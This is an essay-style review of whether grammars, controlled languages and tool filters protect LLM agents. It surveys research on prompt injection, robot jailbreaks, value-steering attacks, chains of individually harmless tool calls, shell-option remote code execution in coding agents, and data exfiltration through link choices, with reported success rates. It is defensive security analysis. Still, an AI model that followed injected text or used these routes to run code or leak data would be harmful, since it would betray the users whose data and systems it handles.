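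In recent controlled languages for prompts, a person still writes the text, but a model interprets it instead of a parser. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CNL-P, which divides a prompt into sections for the agent's role, constraints, data types, variables and steps. The paper's checking tool identified the errors in all 47 test cases, while GPT-4o did so in 76.6 percent. In one case, a prompt passed the region "JP" to a function that accepted only five other countries, and GPT-4o missed the mistake every time.

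Across six classification tasks and five models, CNL-P prompts produced answers about as accurate as those from ordinary prompts. CNL-P lets prompt writers use any words they like in its descriptions, which the model then has to interpret. *PromptMN* (2026) likewise reserves certain keywords and deliberately leaves the prose between them unconstrained. Both may make prompts easier to review and maintain, but neither limits what a writer can ask for in the prose.

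### A valid sentence does not identify its author

*LLM Agents Should Never Execute Raw Commands*, a developer's post from DBA Labs that promotes the company's own grammar engine, argues for parsing every command but offers no measurements. In its example, a model in an administration system is asked to create a user called john and adds an instruction to delete a user called alice. The post proposes a grammar that would reject this combined command, and it lists the automatic rejection of invalid syntax under "safety". But the same grammar accepts "DELETE USER" followed by any username, so the model could still delete alice with a separate, valid command.

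*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) proves a limit on any rule that judges a command by its text alone. The paper studies chat interfaces to industrial machines, where an operator might type "set machine speed to 100 RPM". That command is safe if the machine's light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, and unsafe if the beam is interrupted. Such a rule gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. A rule that answers at random also gets only one of the two right on average.

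A grammar is a rule of this kind, because it accepts or rejects a string based only on the string itself. The proof is about the state of a machine, but the same reasoning applies to who wrote the string. If "forward message 4 to Ben" should be accepted from the user but rejected from a stranger, any grammar will be wrong in one of the two cases.

The safety of input-side parsing therefore depends on whose text reaches the parser. If the parser reads only what the user types, text in an email can't be run as a command. The protection comes from the separate channel, as it did when telephone companies moved their control signals off the voice line. If the system also runs commands that it finds in emails, a hostile sender only has to write a valid one. The parser will accept any valid command, whereas a model might have detected that the request was unusual.

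An assistant that keeps the channels separate also loses much of its usefulness. It can archive message 4 on request, but it can't read the inbox and work out that message 4 is a newsletter unless someone has written a program to recognise newsletters.

### When a model writes the controlled language

Speech systems of the 1990s assumed that users knew exactly how to phrase a command. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, moved that burden to a language model. Users write as they please, and the model translates their requests into controlled sentences. This is output-side placement, and in their system it works as follows:

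1. The developer writes a grammar whose rules pair English-like phrases with pieces of a formal query. A program can then convert a controlled sentence, which they call canonical, into a query.
2. The user asks a question. One in their test data, typing error included, is "which january 2nd meetings is alice attenting".
3. Software builds a prompt from this question and up to 20 similar examples, each with its canonical sentence. It uses probabilities from GPT-3, the model they tested most, to decide which examples are similar.
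4. GPT-3 writes a canonical sentence under a token mask, while a search procedure keeps the ten best partial sentences. The correct result here is "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice".
5. A program converts the sentence into a database query and runs it.

English-like targets might seem pointless to a model that can write code. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that any controlled natural language is for practical purposes a formal language anyway, and has models write proofs in an openly formal one. That is a fair description of languages in Kuhn's top two classes. But Shin and colleagues found that the resemblance to English helped. They compared canonical sentences with formal queries, with and without the mask, on database questions from eight domains. These are GPT-3's average scores across the domains,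 with 200 examples to draw on in each:

| GPT-3 writes | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical sentences | 77% | 63% |
| Formal queries | 66% | 51% |

The mask and the English-like wording each added 11 to 15 points. Some of the mask's gain may come from the search procedure, because the runs without a mask took the most probable token at each step.

One of their examples shows how English wording can help. For "meetings that are not attended by alice", GPT-3 wrote a correct canonical sentence containing the word "not". When writing the formal query under a mask, it used "=" instead of "!=", which selected the meetings that Alice does attend. Both outputs were valid. In a mail assistant that could archive by sender, the same mistake would archive exactly the messages the user wanted to keep.

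These results come from a model released in 2020, and the advantage of English may have shrunk since then. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) already treated the canonical sentence as optional and let the model write the formal version directly.

On a harder dataset of requests to a calendar assistant, GPT-3 reached only 33 percent accuracy with both the mask and canonical sentences. Its canonical sentences were occasionally ambiguous and left out some details that the program needed, so Shin and colleagues had to add simple guessing models to convert them into programs. A developer who does this loses the single defined reading that a controlled language was meant to provide, and adds a source of error after the mask, where the mask can't correct it.

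The prompts in these experiments contained the developer's examples and an honest user's question, with no hostile text. In an agent, the translator's prompt also contains whatever the agent has read. Suppose the mail assistant reads an email containing a friendly, roundabout request for it to pass message 4 on to Ben. A good translator will turn this into "forward message 4 to Ben", because its developer wants it to turn loose phrasing into valid commands. The translator may ignore the request because it came from an email, but that depends on the model's training and not on the controlled language.

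Taukoor and colleagues tested a translator on something close to this. A small model, Mistral 7B, turned typed commands into proposed machine actions. They gave it 132 commands that were hazardous because they asked for values outside the permitted range, tried to bypass a protection, or claimed an approval without evidence. It proposed actions for 123. They then told it to refuse unsafe commands:

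| Type of command | Commands | Actions proposed before | Actions proposed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value out of range | 35 | 30 | 7 |
| Bypass of a protection | 87 | 83 | 66 |
| Unsupported claim of approval | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A grammar that allowed only values within the permitted range would have helped with the first row, because the translator could not have proposed any others. It would not have helped with the last row when the requested action was otherwise valid, because the text cannot show whether someone who claims to have approval actually has it. The test used only ten such commands and one translator, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate.

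Translation can even make a suspicious request look more legitimate. Suppose an email says that the director has urgently approved sending message 4 to Ben. The controlled language can't express the director, the urgency or the approval, so the output is "forward message 4 to Ben". A person who sees only this sentence misses the clues that might have made them doubt the request.

### Whether readable commands help reviewers

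Defenders of controlled languages can reply that a person should approve each command before it runs, and that people understand "forward message 4 to Ben" better than a block of JSON. That is plausible, particularly for users who don't program. But someone who doesn't know the language's rules may read a sentence in its ordinary English sense when the parser uses another. Controlled languages can also be hard to read. The two non-technical people who rated CNL-P found it less readable because they did not understand its types and variables.

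A reviewer can also understand a command without knowing enough to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request is readable, and the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

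They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
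| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

A controlled sentence such as "forward message 4 to Ben" gives a reviewer roughly the same information as the second screen, with which people approved more than 40% of unsafe requests. Adding the user's restriction and the log of steps, neither of which is in the command, lowered that share by another 10.8 points. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, but it is uncertain because the interval included zero. When the fault was visible in the command itself, reviewers still approved 10 of 40 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 40 with the consequence statement.

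Real reviewers may do worse than the people in the experiment, who had a reason to stay alert because half the requests were unsafe. A user who has approved a hundred harmless commands may stop reading them. In another study of oversight, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps. Both studies tested other kinds of display, so they don't show how much controlled sentences would help compared with JSON.

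A controlled language has one clear advantage for review. Its grammar links sentences to commands, so software can translate the command about to run back into the matching sentence and display it. The reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own description, which may be false if the agent has followed an injection. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle in their consequence screen, which takes its facts from a separate recorder and never from the agent. The screen also needs a program that traces where each file came from, which detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations in their tests. For the rest, the reviewer would see an accurate description of the command but no warning about its consequence.

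## Harmful use of permitted commands

A grammar blocks every attack that needs a command outside L(G), but an attacker can still try to use any command in L(G) that serves his purpose. Let H(g, s) be the set of commands that would achieve the attacker's goal g when the inbox is in state s. If H(g, s) and L(G) have no command in common, the attack fails whatever the email says. If they overlap, the attack succeeds only if the attacker can get the model to choose a command from the overlap.

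Either the user or an attacker may want the agent to issue the same string, such as "forward 3 to Anna". The earlier proof by Taukoor and colleagues implies that no grammar can accept the string in one case and reject it in the other. Costa and colleagues' system can separate the two cases because it tracks where the data in the agent's context came from, information a grammar engine does not have.

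Some goals have no permitted command and others have several:

| Attacker's goal | Command that achieves it |
|---|---|
| Receive the salary letter at an outside address | None |
| Destroy the bank's fraud warning | None |
| Keep the user from noticing the fraud warning | "archive 12" |
| Get the salary letter to Ben, whose mailbox the attacker can read | "forward 4 to Ben" |
| Get Carla to open a malicious link | "forward 7 to Carla", where the attacker wrote message 7 |
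| Leave the newsletters where they are | "stop" |

An attacker who can't delete the fraud warning will probably hide it instead, so removing "delete" only helps if he has no good substitute. The assistant can also send Carla the attacker's link from an address she trusts, even though it can't write any text of its own. The attacker has already written the text in a message, and the assistant only has to forward it.

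The restriction works best when the attack and the task need quite different tools. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to invite Bob to a code repository, accept the invitation on his behalf and star the repository. The injected text instructs the agent to place the attacker's login key on the machine, which requires one tool to create a folder and another to download a file. The attacker had planted text in four places, which makes a model more likely to obey, but the attack failed because neither tool was in the set that the defence had derived from the user's request.

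### Robots with a fixed list of functions

Robots make a good test of the argument because many accept only a fixed list of commands. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*: a self-driving model that writes driving plans, a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes spoken requests. The Go2's model had 24 functions for moving and sensing, and an attacker could not add any. These experiments tested jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and did not test indirect injection.

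For each system they chose seven harmful tasks, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times with each method. These are the successes out of 35:

| System | Direct request | Request repeated without the harmful details | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving model | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

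PAIR is an older method for attacking chatbots, in which one model writes a prompt, another scores the reply, and the first revises the prompt. It did poorly on robots partly because the replies often called functions that the robot did not have, so the fixed interface did stop some attacks. RoboPAIR gives the attacking model the robot's list of functions and checks that each reply uses only those. With these two changes, the attack succeeded every time. Robey and colleagues did not measure the changes separately, but together they show that an attacker can adapt to a restriction by learning what it permits.

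The second column shows a simpler method. After the robot had refused a request that mentioned the harm, the researchers asked only for the movements, such as walking forward and sitting down, and the Go2 complied in 34 of 35 trials. Robey and colleagues point out that walking forward is harmful only if someone is standing in the way. Every harmful task in their Go2 test combined ordinary functions. Covert surveillance, for example, consisted of walking, crouching, taking a picture and describing the people in it.

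A shorter list of permitted commands would have helped in one case. The Go2 robot dog had a function for switching off its own obstacle avoidance, and the researchers used it to make the dog walk into things. The manufacturer could have left that function out, but not the commands for walking, which a robot dog needs.

These results are two years old and involve models as early as GPT-3.5, so the rates may be much lower on current robots. Only the Jackal and the Go2 had a fixed set of functions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a later survey, objects that methods like RoboPAIR need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target, but the researchers needed little of either to repeat a request in neutral words. It also describes models that refuse in words but output the harmful action anyway. A grammar that permits only commands would remove the refusal from such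 an output and keep the action.

### Steering a choice among permitted options

Sometimes an attacker only wants the agent to choose the wrong option while doing its assigned task. The benchmark paper *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation. One hotel's listing contains text that tells the model always to pick that hotel. A grammar that allows only the names of listed hotels does not prevent this, because the attacker's hotel is on the list.

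An attacker can manipulate even a model that may only answer yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one that reads a single file and reports only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can make it give the wrong answer but can't do anything else. Debenedetti and colleagues score attacks with ordinary code rather than a model, partly because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model that evaluates it. A shopping agent described in a later section could only search and click, yet attackers misled it in 31.7 percent of cases.

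*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of attack in 90 cases from office work, software projects and an online marketplace. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to use the refund amount authorised in the platform's order record, $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites a false refund policy that would raise the amount to $1,074.99. The task requires a refund either way, and a grammar that accepts dollar amounts accepts both figures. The harm was in a structured value, such as an amount or an access level, in 52 cases and in free text, which the next section covers, in the other 38.

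Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0 percent of the time without a defence and 15.4 percent with one that checked each call against a tool policy. The policy made little difference because the agent generally used the tools the task required, but with the wrong values. A different defence tried to detect and remove injected text. It cut the success rate to 2.4 percent for attacks that stated the attacker's objective, but attacks that made false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 percent of the time.

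An attacker doesn't have to write anything that looks like an instruction. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to forward a payroll question to whoever handles payroll, and the user's records show that this is Anna. An email falsely announcing that Ben has taken over could be enough to make the assistant produce "forward 5 to Ben".

The rates in this benchmark assume that the user's task reaches the decision the attacker prepared for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually can't arrange this, so planted text would succeed less often in practice. But a dishonest buyer in a refund dispute can be fairly sure that somebody will decide whether to grant a refund.

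Attackers can also influence which tool an agent selects. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside parties offer tools with descriptions for the model to read. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), the attacker runs an MCP server that the user has enabled. The attacker writes the description of a logging tool so that the agent will call it after finishing the real task, and can keep whatever arguments the agent sends. The attack doesn't require access to the user's request or the agent's instructions. The extra call is valid because the user has made the tool available.

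### AgentDojo's tool filter

A developer can respond by removing the tools that a task does not need. AgentDojo includes a defence of this kind, called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the model selects the tools required for the user's request, and the others become unavailable for the rest of the task. If the user wants a summary of recent emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading mail and loses the one for sending it.

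In effect, the filter gives each request its own smaller command language. For "archive the newsletters", the mail assistant would lose its 100 forward commands and keep 41 others. Of these, 24 are authorised and 17 archive the wrong message. For "send the accountant's message to Anna", the assistant needs to read and forward, so it would keep 121 commands. Only one of the 100 forward commands is correct, but the filter keeps the other 99 because it selects tools, not their arguments.

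Debenedetti and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-4o on a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. It lowered the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, later recalculated the results for 76 of the tasks from the published logs. For these tasks, the filter cut attack success from 45.7 to 6.5 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7 percent of them with the filter and 67.1 percent without it. The filter greatly improved security without measurably reducing task completion because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacks require writing or sending.

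The filter fails when the tools needed for the task are also sufficient for the attack, which is true of 17 percent of AgentDojo's test cases. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, so it needs one tool to read the file and another to send money. Those tools are also enough to carry out an injected instruction to send money to the attacker's account.

If all the remaining successes came from that 17 percent, the attacks succeeded in roughly 44 percent (7.5/17) of the cases where they were still possible, which is close to the success rate with no defence. The assumption may not hold exactly, because the model may sometimes have kept tools it did not need. But the result fits the idea that removing tools makes some attacks impossible and does little to stop the others.

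Debenedetti and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. Sometimes the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, because the result of one step determines the next. And if a user gives an agent several tasks in one conversation, an injection could tell it to wait for a task that requires the tool the attack needs.

How often planning fails depends heavily on the tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. It introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such changes, with 560 attack cases, on which the tool filter severely reduced the number of tasks completed. The tasks also contain helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent can't solve them by ignoring all third-party instructions.

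The evidence from other systems is mixed. In *VeriGrey* (2026), a tool filter in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, prevented many attacks, and the agent still produced a patch for every task. *VeriGrey* calls the filter a partial fix. *Les Dissonances* (2025) found a tool filter the most effective of the defences it tested against malicious tools, but for a question about stock prices the filter also removed the search engine that the agent needed. When attackers wrote in a tool's description that the tool was necessary, they succeeded about as often as with no filter. A language model chooses which tools to keep, so the filter is safe only if attackers can't write any of the text the model reads. AgentDojo's tool descriptions meet this condition because they come from the developer.

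A newer model may also resist the old attacks without a filter. In a small pilot, Shavit ran GPT-5.2 on 10 of the tasks with two attacks each, and the model followed the injection in none of the 20 runs. This is little evidence of how it would handle attacks written for it, but it means that the drop from 45.7 to 6.5 percent was measured on an agent that was easy to mislead. With a more resistant agent, the filter would prevent fewer successful attacks, but the agent still could not use the tools the filter removes, whatever the attacker wrote.

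### Harmless commands that do harm together

Suppose message 6 lists salaries by staff number and message 11 lists the staff numbers with names. Ben would learn little from either message alone, but if the assistant forwards him both, he can work out what everyone earns.

A grammar for single commands can't prevent this, because the engine starts a new parse for each command. After "forward 6 to Ben", the parser is back in its initial state. To block the pair, a developer must either forbid one of the two commands entirely or add a rule that depends on earlier commands, a method that a later section covers.

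*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks built from sequences of requests that each seem harmless. In its main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy contains everything, and then to clear out old archive files. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. Removing bulk deletion from the grammar would not help much, since an ordinary delete command could also remove the archive.

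Each of the 483 cases has a chain of two to six tool calls, in which every call except the last is harmless by itself. Software ran each chain in a simulated environment to check that it worked. The agent under test then received a conversation in which the earlier calls had already taken place, and a model playing the user had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call. The simulated user succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases, averaged over eight models.

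The experiment favored the attacker in several ways. He was the user, he knew all the tools and data, and he could give the agent an invented history. GPT-4.1 both planned the chains and judged whether the attacks had succeeded. The full chain raised the success rate, but most of the final steps worked without it. In the 390 cases where Li and colleagues compared the two approaches, asking for only the final step worked 72.8 percent of the time, against 95.1 percent with the full chain.

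With real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to find out what data existed, the success rate fell to 35.5 percent on 32 tasks. Without a prepared chain, it was 12.5 percent. These conditions are closer to what an outsider would face, but with only 32 tasks the rates are approximate.

Prompting GPT-4.1 to consider the whole conversation and weigh harms and benefits before each call cut the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4 to 58.6 percent, but the rate was back up to 86.7 percent by the third turn.

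All of these attacks came directly from the user. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes attack chains that begin with planted text, so they are also relevant to agents with honest users. In one example, text on a web page sends the agent to an inbox, where more text leads it to change the membership of a Slack workspace, although the user only wanted it to read a page.

### Measuring the worst case

None of this makes a smaller command language pointless. Even an attacker who controls every choice the model makes can only choose from what is there. If harm(c, s) is the damage that command c does in state s, the worst that a single command from a language L can do is:

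```
D(L, s) = the maximum of harm(c, s) over all c in L
```

Removing commands from L can lower this maximum but never raise it, and the same holds for the worst sequence of a given length. This is true however the model behaves, so it is a much firmer claim than any measured success rate.

However, this claim concerns the worst outcome, not how often harm occurs. In the earlier example of a reluctant mail assistant, the mask made forwarding ten times as likely, although the worst possible command stayed the same.

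The number of commands is a poor measure of damage. A language with only two commands, "stop" and "forward everything to everyone", is far smaller than the mail assistant's and far more dangerous. It is more informative to list the worst result for each version of a grammar:

| Commands in the grammar | Number | Worst single command | Worst ten commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | Shows the most sensitive message to the wrong colleague | Ten such disclosures |
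| Forwarding only to Anna | 61 | Shows the most sensitive message to Anna | Shows her ten messages |
| No forwarding | 41 | Hides the most urgent message | Hides ten messages |
| Only "read" and "stop" | 21 | Leaves the task undone | Leaves the task undone |

Cutting the number of commands from 61 to 41 probably matters more than cutting it from 141 to 61, because the user can retrieve an archived message but can't make Anna forget what she has read.

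Researchers use similar measures for agents with many tools. *PRISM* (2026) marks tools as high-risk if their effects are irreversible or they can leak data, and it aims to reduce the privileges an attacker can reach after a successful injection. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* reports the exposed risky tools, both unweighted and weighted by risk. It also records whether the tool an attacker wanted was available at the moment of the injection. An attack success rate alone doesn't show whether an attack failed because the agent lacked the tool or because the model happened to ignore the injected text.

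Deciding which tools are risky takes some care. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or send something, and one that fetches web pages. In replays of logged attacks, exempting the 44 reading tools from checks did not change how often attackers reached a harmful step. With his strictest set of checks, that rate was 2.0 percent, but it rose to 5.8 percent when he also exempted the web tool, because a web address can carry data out. A developer could easily misclassify this tool, since fetching a page looks like reading.

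A tester can also look for the worst case by replacing the model with an attacker. The strongest attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tries every variant of every attack in a library and floods the user with approval requests. A separate program then compares each call that ran with what the user's request authorised. The mail assistant has only 141 commands, so a tester can try each one without a library. A program can also check all 19,881 possible pairs if someone can specify which are harmful, but there are about 3 × 10²¹ sessions of ten commands, too many to try one by one.

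Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set the strictest target. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. If archiving the wrong message counts as harmful, the mail assistant would have to lose both "forward" and "archive" as soon as it read its first email, so it could no longer sort the newsletters.

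## Free text, shell options and links inside a permitted command

The mail assistant cannot write a word of its own, so users would soon ask its developer for a reply command:

```
COMMAND  →  ...  |  "reply " N " with " TEXT
TEXT     →  any string of up to 100 printable characters
```

The grammar engine still ensures that every reply names one of the 20 messages, but it accepts any text in the reply. TEXT is an open argument, a part of a command that the grammar leaves free or nearly free. Replies also bypass the assistant's best protection, the limit to five contacts, because they go to whoever sent the message. If an attacker sent message 9, the assistant can send him the salary letter in replies, 100 characters at a time.

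Most real tools have open arguments. *SilentProbe* (2026) audited 721,320 parameters in public specifications of web services. It found that 7.5 percent had a list of permitted values, 6.6 percent a required pattern or format, and 1.1 percent numeric limits. The other 84.8 percent had none of these. The count apparently ignores basic data types, so it would treat a yes-or-no field as unconstrained. The share of open fields must therefore be somewhat lower.

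The schemas that contain these fields are usually sound. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found no fatal error in any tool's schema. Developers often put further restrictions in prose. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined a sample of 1,856 tools and found that 77 percent of parameter descriptions included some rule about the input, though fewer than 2 percent gave security guidance. A grammar engine doesn't enforce rules written in prose, so they depend on the model to follow them.

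### A second program reads the text

The text in an open argument usually goes on to another program, which may interpret it in its own language:

| Open argument | What reads it next | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The shell | Any installed program runs |
| Database query | The database | Records change or disappear |
| Web address | The server at that address | The server logs whatever the address contains |
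| Chat message | The messaging app | The app loads a link to show a preview |
| Email body | The recipient's own agent | The agent follows instructions in the text |

The chat message is probably the least obvious case. The security company PromptArmor points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically load links to display previews. If an injection makes an agent write a link that contains private data, loading the preview can send that data to the attacker's server before anyone clicks the link.

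An attacker can aim for any string that both the free-text field and the program that reads it accept. If a shell reads a 100-character field, the attacker can aim for any shell command of up to 100 characters, even if the agent's own grammar has only one command.

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) described injection attacks in similar terms, as an attacker's input to one component making another do something its designer did not intend. They note that shells and databases can usually perform arbitrary computation, although developers want only a small part of that capability.

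### Shell commands that run without approval

Many coding agents have a list of shell commands that they may run without asking the user, such as commands for searching files or viewing a project's history. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in October 2025, shows that such lists can permit far more than their developers intended. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of his choice on someone else's machine. The report describes successful attacks on three popular agents, which it does not name because the flaws were still being disclosed to the vendors.

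Most such agents start the permitted program directly, without a shell, so an attacker can't simply append another command. But programs accept options that change what they do, and many agents checked only the program's name. Some ordinary search and development tools have options that write files or start other programs, so an agent allowed to run one of these tools with any option can in effect run anything.

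The three agents failed in different ways:

- One agent could run a project's tests without approval, and the test command had an option for starting another program.
- The developers of another agent had blocked well-known dangerous options with text patterns. Two permitted commands had no such filter, and the researchers used one to write a file and the other to run it.
- A third agent had a separate handler for each tool, a piece of the developer's code that built the command from the model's search term. The handler put the term where the program also accepted options, so a term that looked like an option worked as one.

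In every case, a single prompt was enough, and the agent never asked for approval. The researchers typed the prompts themselves, but they say the same text also works in code comments, repositories or log output. They give no success rates and do not say how many agents they tested, so their belief that such flaws are common is a professional judgement.

A grammar prevents these attacks only if it restricts the options as well as the program's name. Whoever writes such a grammar has to understand what every permitted option does, and common tools have hundreds of options. Generating the grammar automatically does not remove this work. For example, NVIDIA generated its Bash grammars from the commands' help texts, which normally list dangerous options next to harmless ones.

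Trail of Bits considers a sandbox the most effective remedy. The operating system or a container restricts which files and network connections the agent's programs can reach, so a dangerous option can do less damage even if nobody anticipated it. The permissions are hard to set because a sandbox strict enough to stop an attack may also stop the agent from installing a library the project needs.

Where a sandbox is not possible, Trail of Bits recommends a handler for each tool, with shell interpretation switched off and a separator before the model's text. The separator tells the program to treat everything after it as data, even if it looks like an option, much as a parameterised query does for a database. Developers who use neither a sandbox nor handlers should drastically cut the list of permitted commands and check it against public catalogues of programs that attackers misuse. Trail of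 Bits calls this approach "fundamentally a losing battle".

### Simple languages and parsers that agree

Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and others developed language-theoretic security, or LangSec, as a general approach to such problems. The approach, as summarised in LangSec's *The View from the Tower of Babel*, is for developers to define all valid inputs as a formal language and write an input handler that recognises exactly that language.

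Sassaman and colleagues derive two rules from this. An input language should be as simple as the task allows, because every increase in its power gives an attacker more to exploit. Two components that exchange messages must also parse them in the same way.

The rules are connected because parsers for simple languages are easier to compare. Deterministic context-free grammars require a stack to parse but never leave the parser a choice of steps, and an algorithm can decide whether any two of them define the same language. No algorithm can do this for every pair of context-free grammars. A developer who makes the command language too complex may therefore be unable to prove that the security check and the tool interpret it the same way.

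Dejector, a tool from 2005, applies both rules to databases. It takes a set of known-good queries and removes from the database's grammar every rule that those queries do not use. If a mail program only looks up messages by sender, the remaining grammar allows lookups by sender but not deletions. Dejector uses PostgreSQL's own parser, so it and the database cannot parse a query differently, but this ties it to one version of that parser. It also does not restrict the values in a query, so an injected lookup of the wrong sender passes because it has the same structure as a legitimate one.

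Serious failures have occurred when two parsers read the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe a case in which the authorities that issue website certificates read a site's name in full, while vulnerable browsers stopped at a special character in the middle. An attacker could obtain a certificate for a name he controlled, and those browsers would accept it as proof that his site was PayPal.

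An agent's calls can have the same problem if one program checks them and another executes them. Sassaman and colleagues mention web addresses that contain the same field twice, where no standard defines which value counts. If a tool call named two recipients in this way, the checker might approve one while the mail program used the other. Constrained decoding helps because a grammar can require each field exactly once and in a fixed order. It helps less inside an open string. Two vulnerabilities in PostgreSQL arose because a validator and the database could interpret the same text using different character encodings, and therefore differ on where it ended.

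*CBCL* (2026), which presents an agent communication language built on LangSec principles, cites an argument by von Hippel and Miyazono that AI security is fundamentally a LangSec problem. The argument is convincing for the path from the agent to its tools, but the mail assistant also reads English, which has no exact grammar that a program could enforce. Sassaman and colleagues hold that a system whose valid inputs cannot be simply parsed cannot in practice be made secure. Taken literally, their position means that no agent that acts on ordinary email can be made secure in practice, however strict its output grammar.

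### Measuring the room for data

An attacker who wants to steal data needs the agent's commands to carry it. Capacity measures how much they can carry. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs that the grammar allows:

```
capacity of L = log2 |L| bits

original mail assistant, one command:    log2 141       ≈ 7.1 bits
original mail assistant, ten commands:   10 × log2 141  ≈ 71 bits
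a field of 100 printable characters:     100 × log2 95  ≈ 657 bits
```

The last line uses the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the standard English character set. A 16-digit card number needs about 53 bits. The original assistant could therefore, in theory, encode one card number across eight commands, while a single reply has room for twelve card numbers.

Capacity is an upper limit, and the attacker often gets less, because he may not see which command the agent chose and the agent may encode the data incorrectly. For example, an attacker who can read only Ben's mailbox can distinguish 21 outcomes per command, because either one of the 20 messages arrives or none does. He then gets at most 4.4 bits from the choice instead of 7.1.

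The measure can also make a command look safer than it is. "Forward 4 to Ben" is one choice among 141, but it sends Ben the whole salary letter, because the mail program fills in the contents. Capacity limits a leak only if the attacker learns nothing from a command except which one the agent chose. It also doesn't count information outside the text of the commands, such as the delay between them.

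### Links that an agent may open but not change

Web addresses are a common way for agents to leak data, because opening a page sends its full address to the server. An attacker can inject instructions telling the agent to add a private detail to the attacker's address and open it. To prevent this, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it had received them. ChatGPT could no longer write an address as free text, but it could still choose which of those links to open.

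Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that an agent can leak private data through its choice of which links to open. A researcher at the security company sent a user an email containing injected instructions and many complete links. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with the mailbox, it read the email and opened some of the links without changing them, and the user did not have to click on anything. The server's record of which links ChatGPT had opened revealed the data.

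If an agent chooses among k links, each choice carries up to log2 k bits. With 32 links, each choice carries up to 5 bits, so eleven choices can carry a card number. Removing the free field greatly reduced how much each request could carry, but the attacker could make up for it with more requests.

Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025. Its timeline lists a 100 percent success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, and Radware made it public on January 8, 2026.

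Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained a stricter rule without mentioning ZombieAgent. An agent may load a link automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secret. If the crawler has not seen the address, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

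This rule also lets the agent choose which indexed pages to open. The security blog Embrace The Red, in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, calls the rule a significant improvement but notes that a large website may already have enough indexed pages to encode data. OpenAI's technical paper describes the same weakness. The blog suggests that an agent should not visit the same address twice in a session, which would reduce the leak but not eliminate it. An agent that makes 32 visits, choosing freely among 32 pages each time, can convey up to 160 bits. If it must visit each page exactly once, the order can still convey log2(32!), or about 118 bits.

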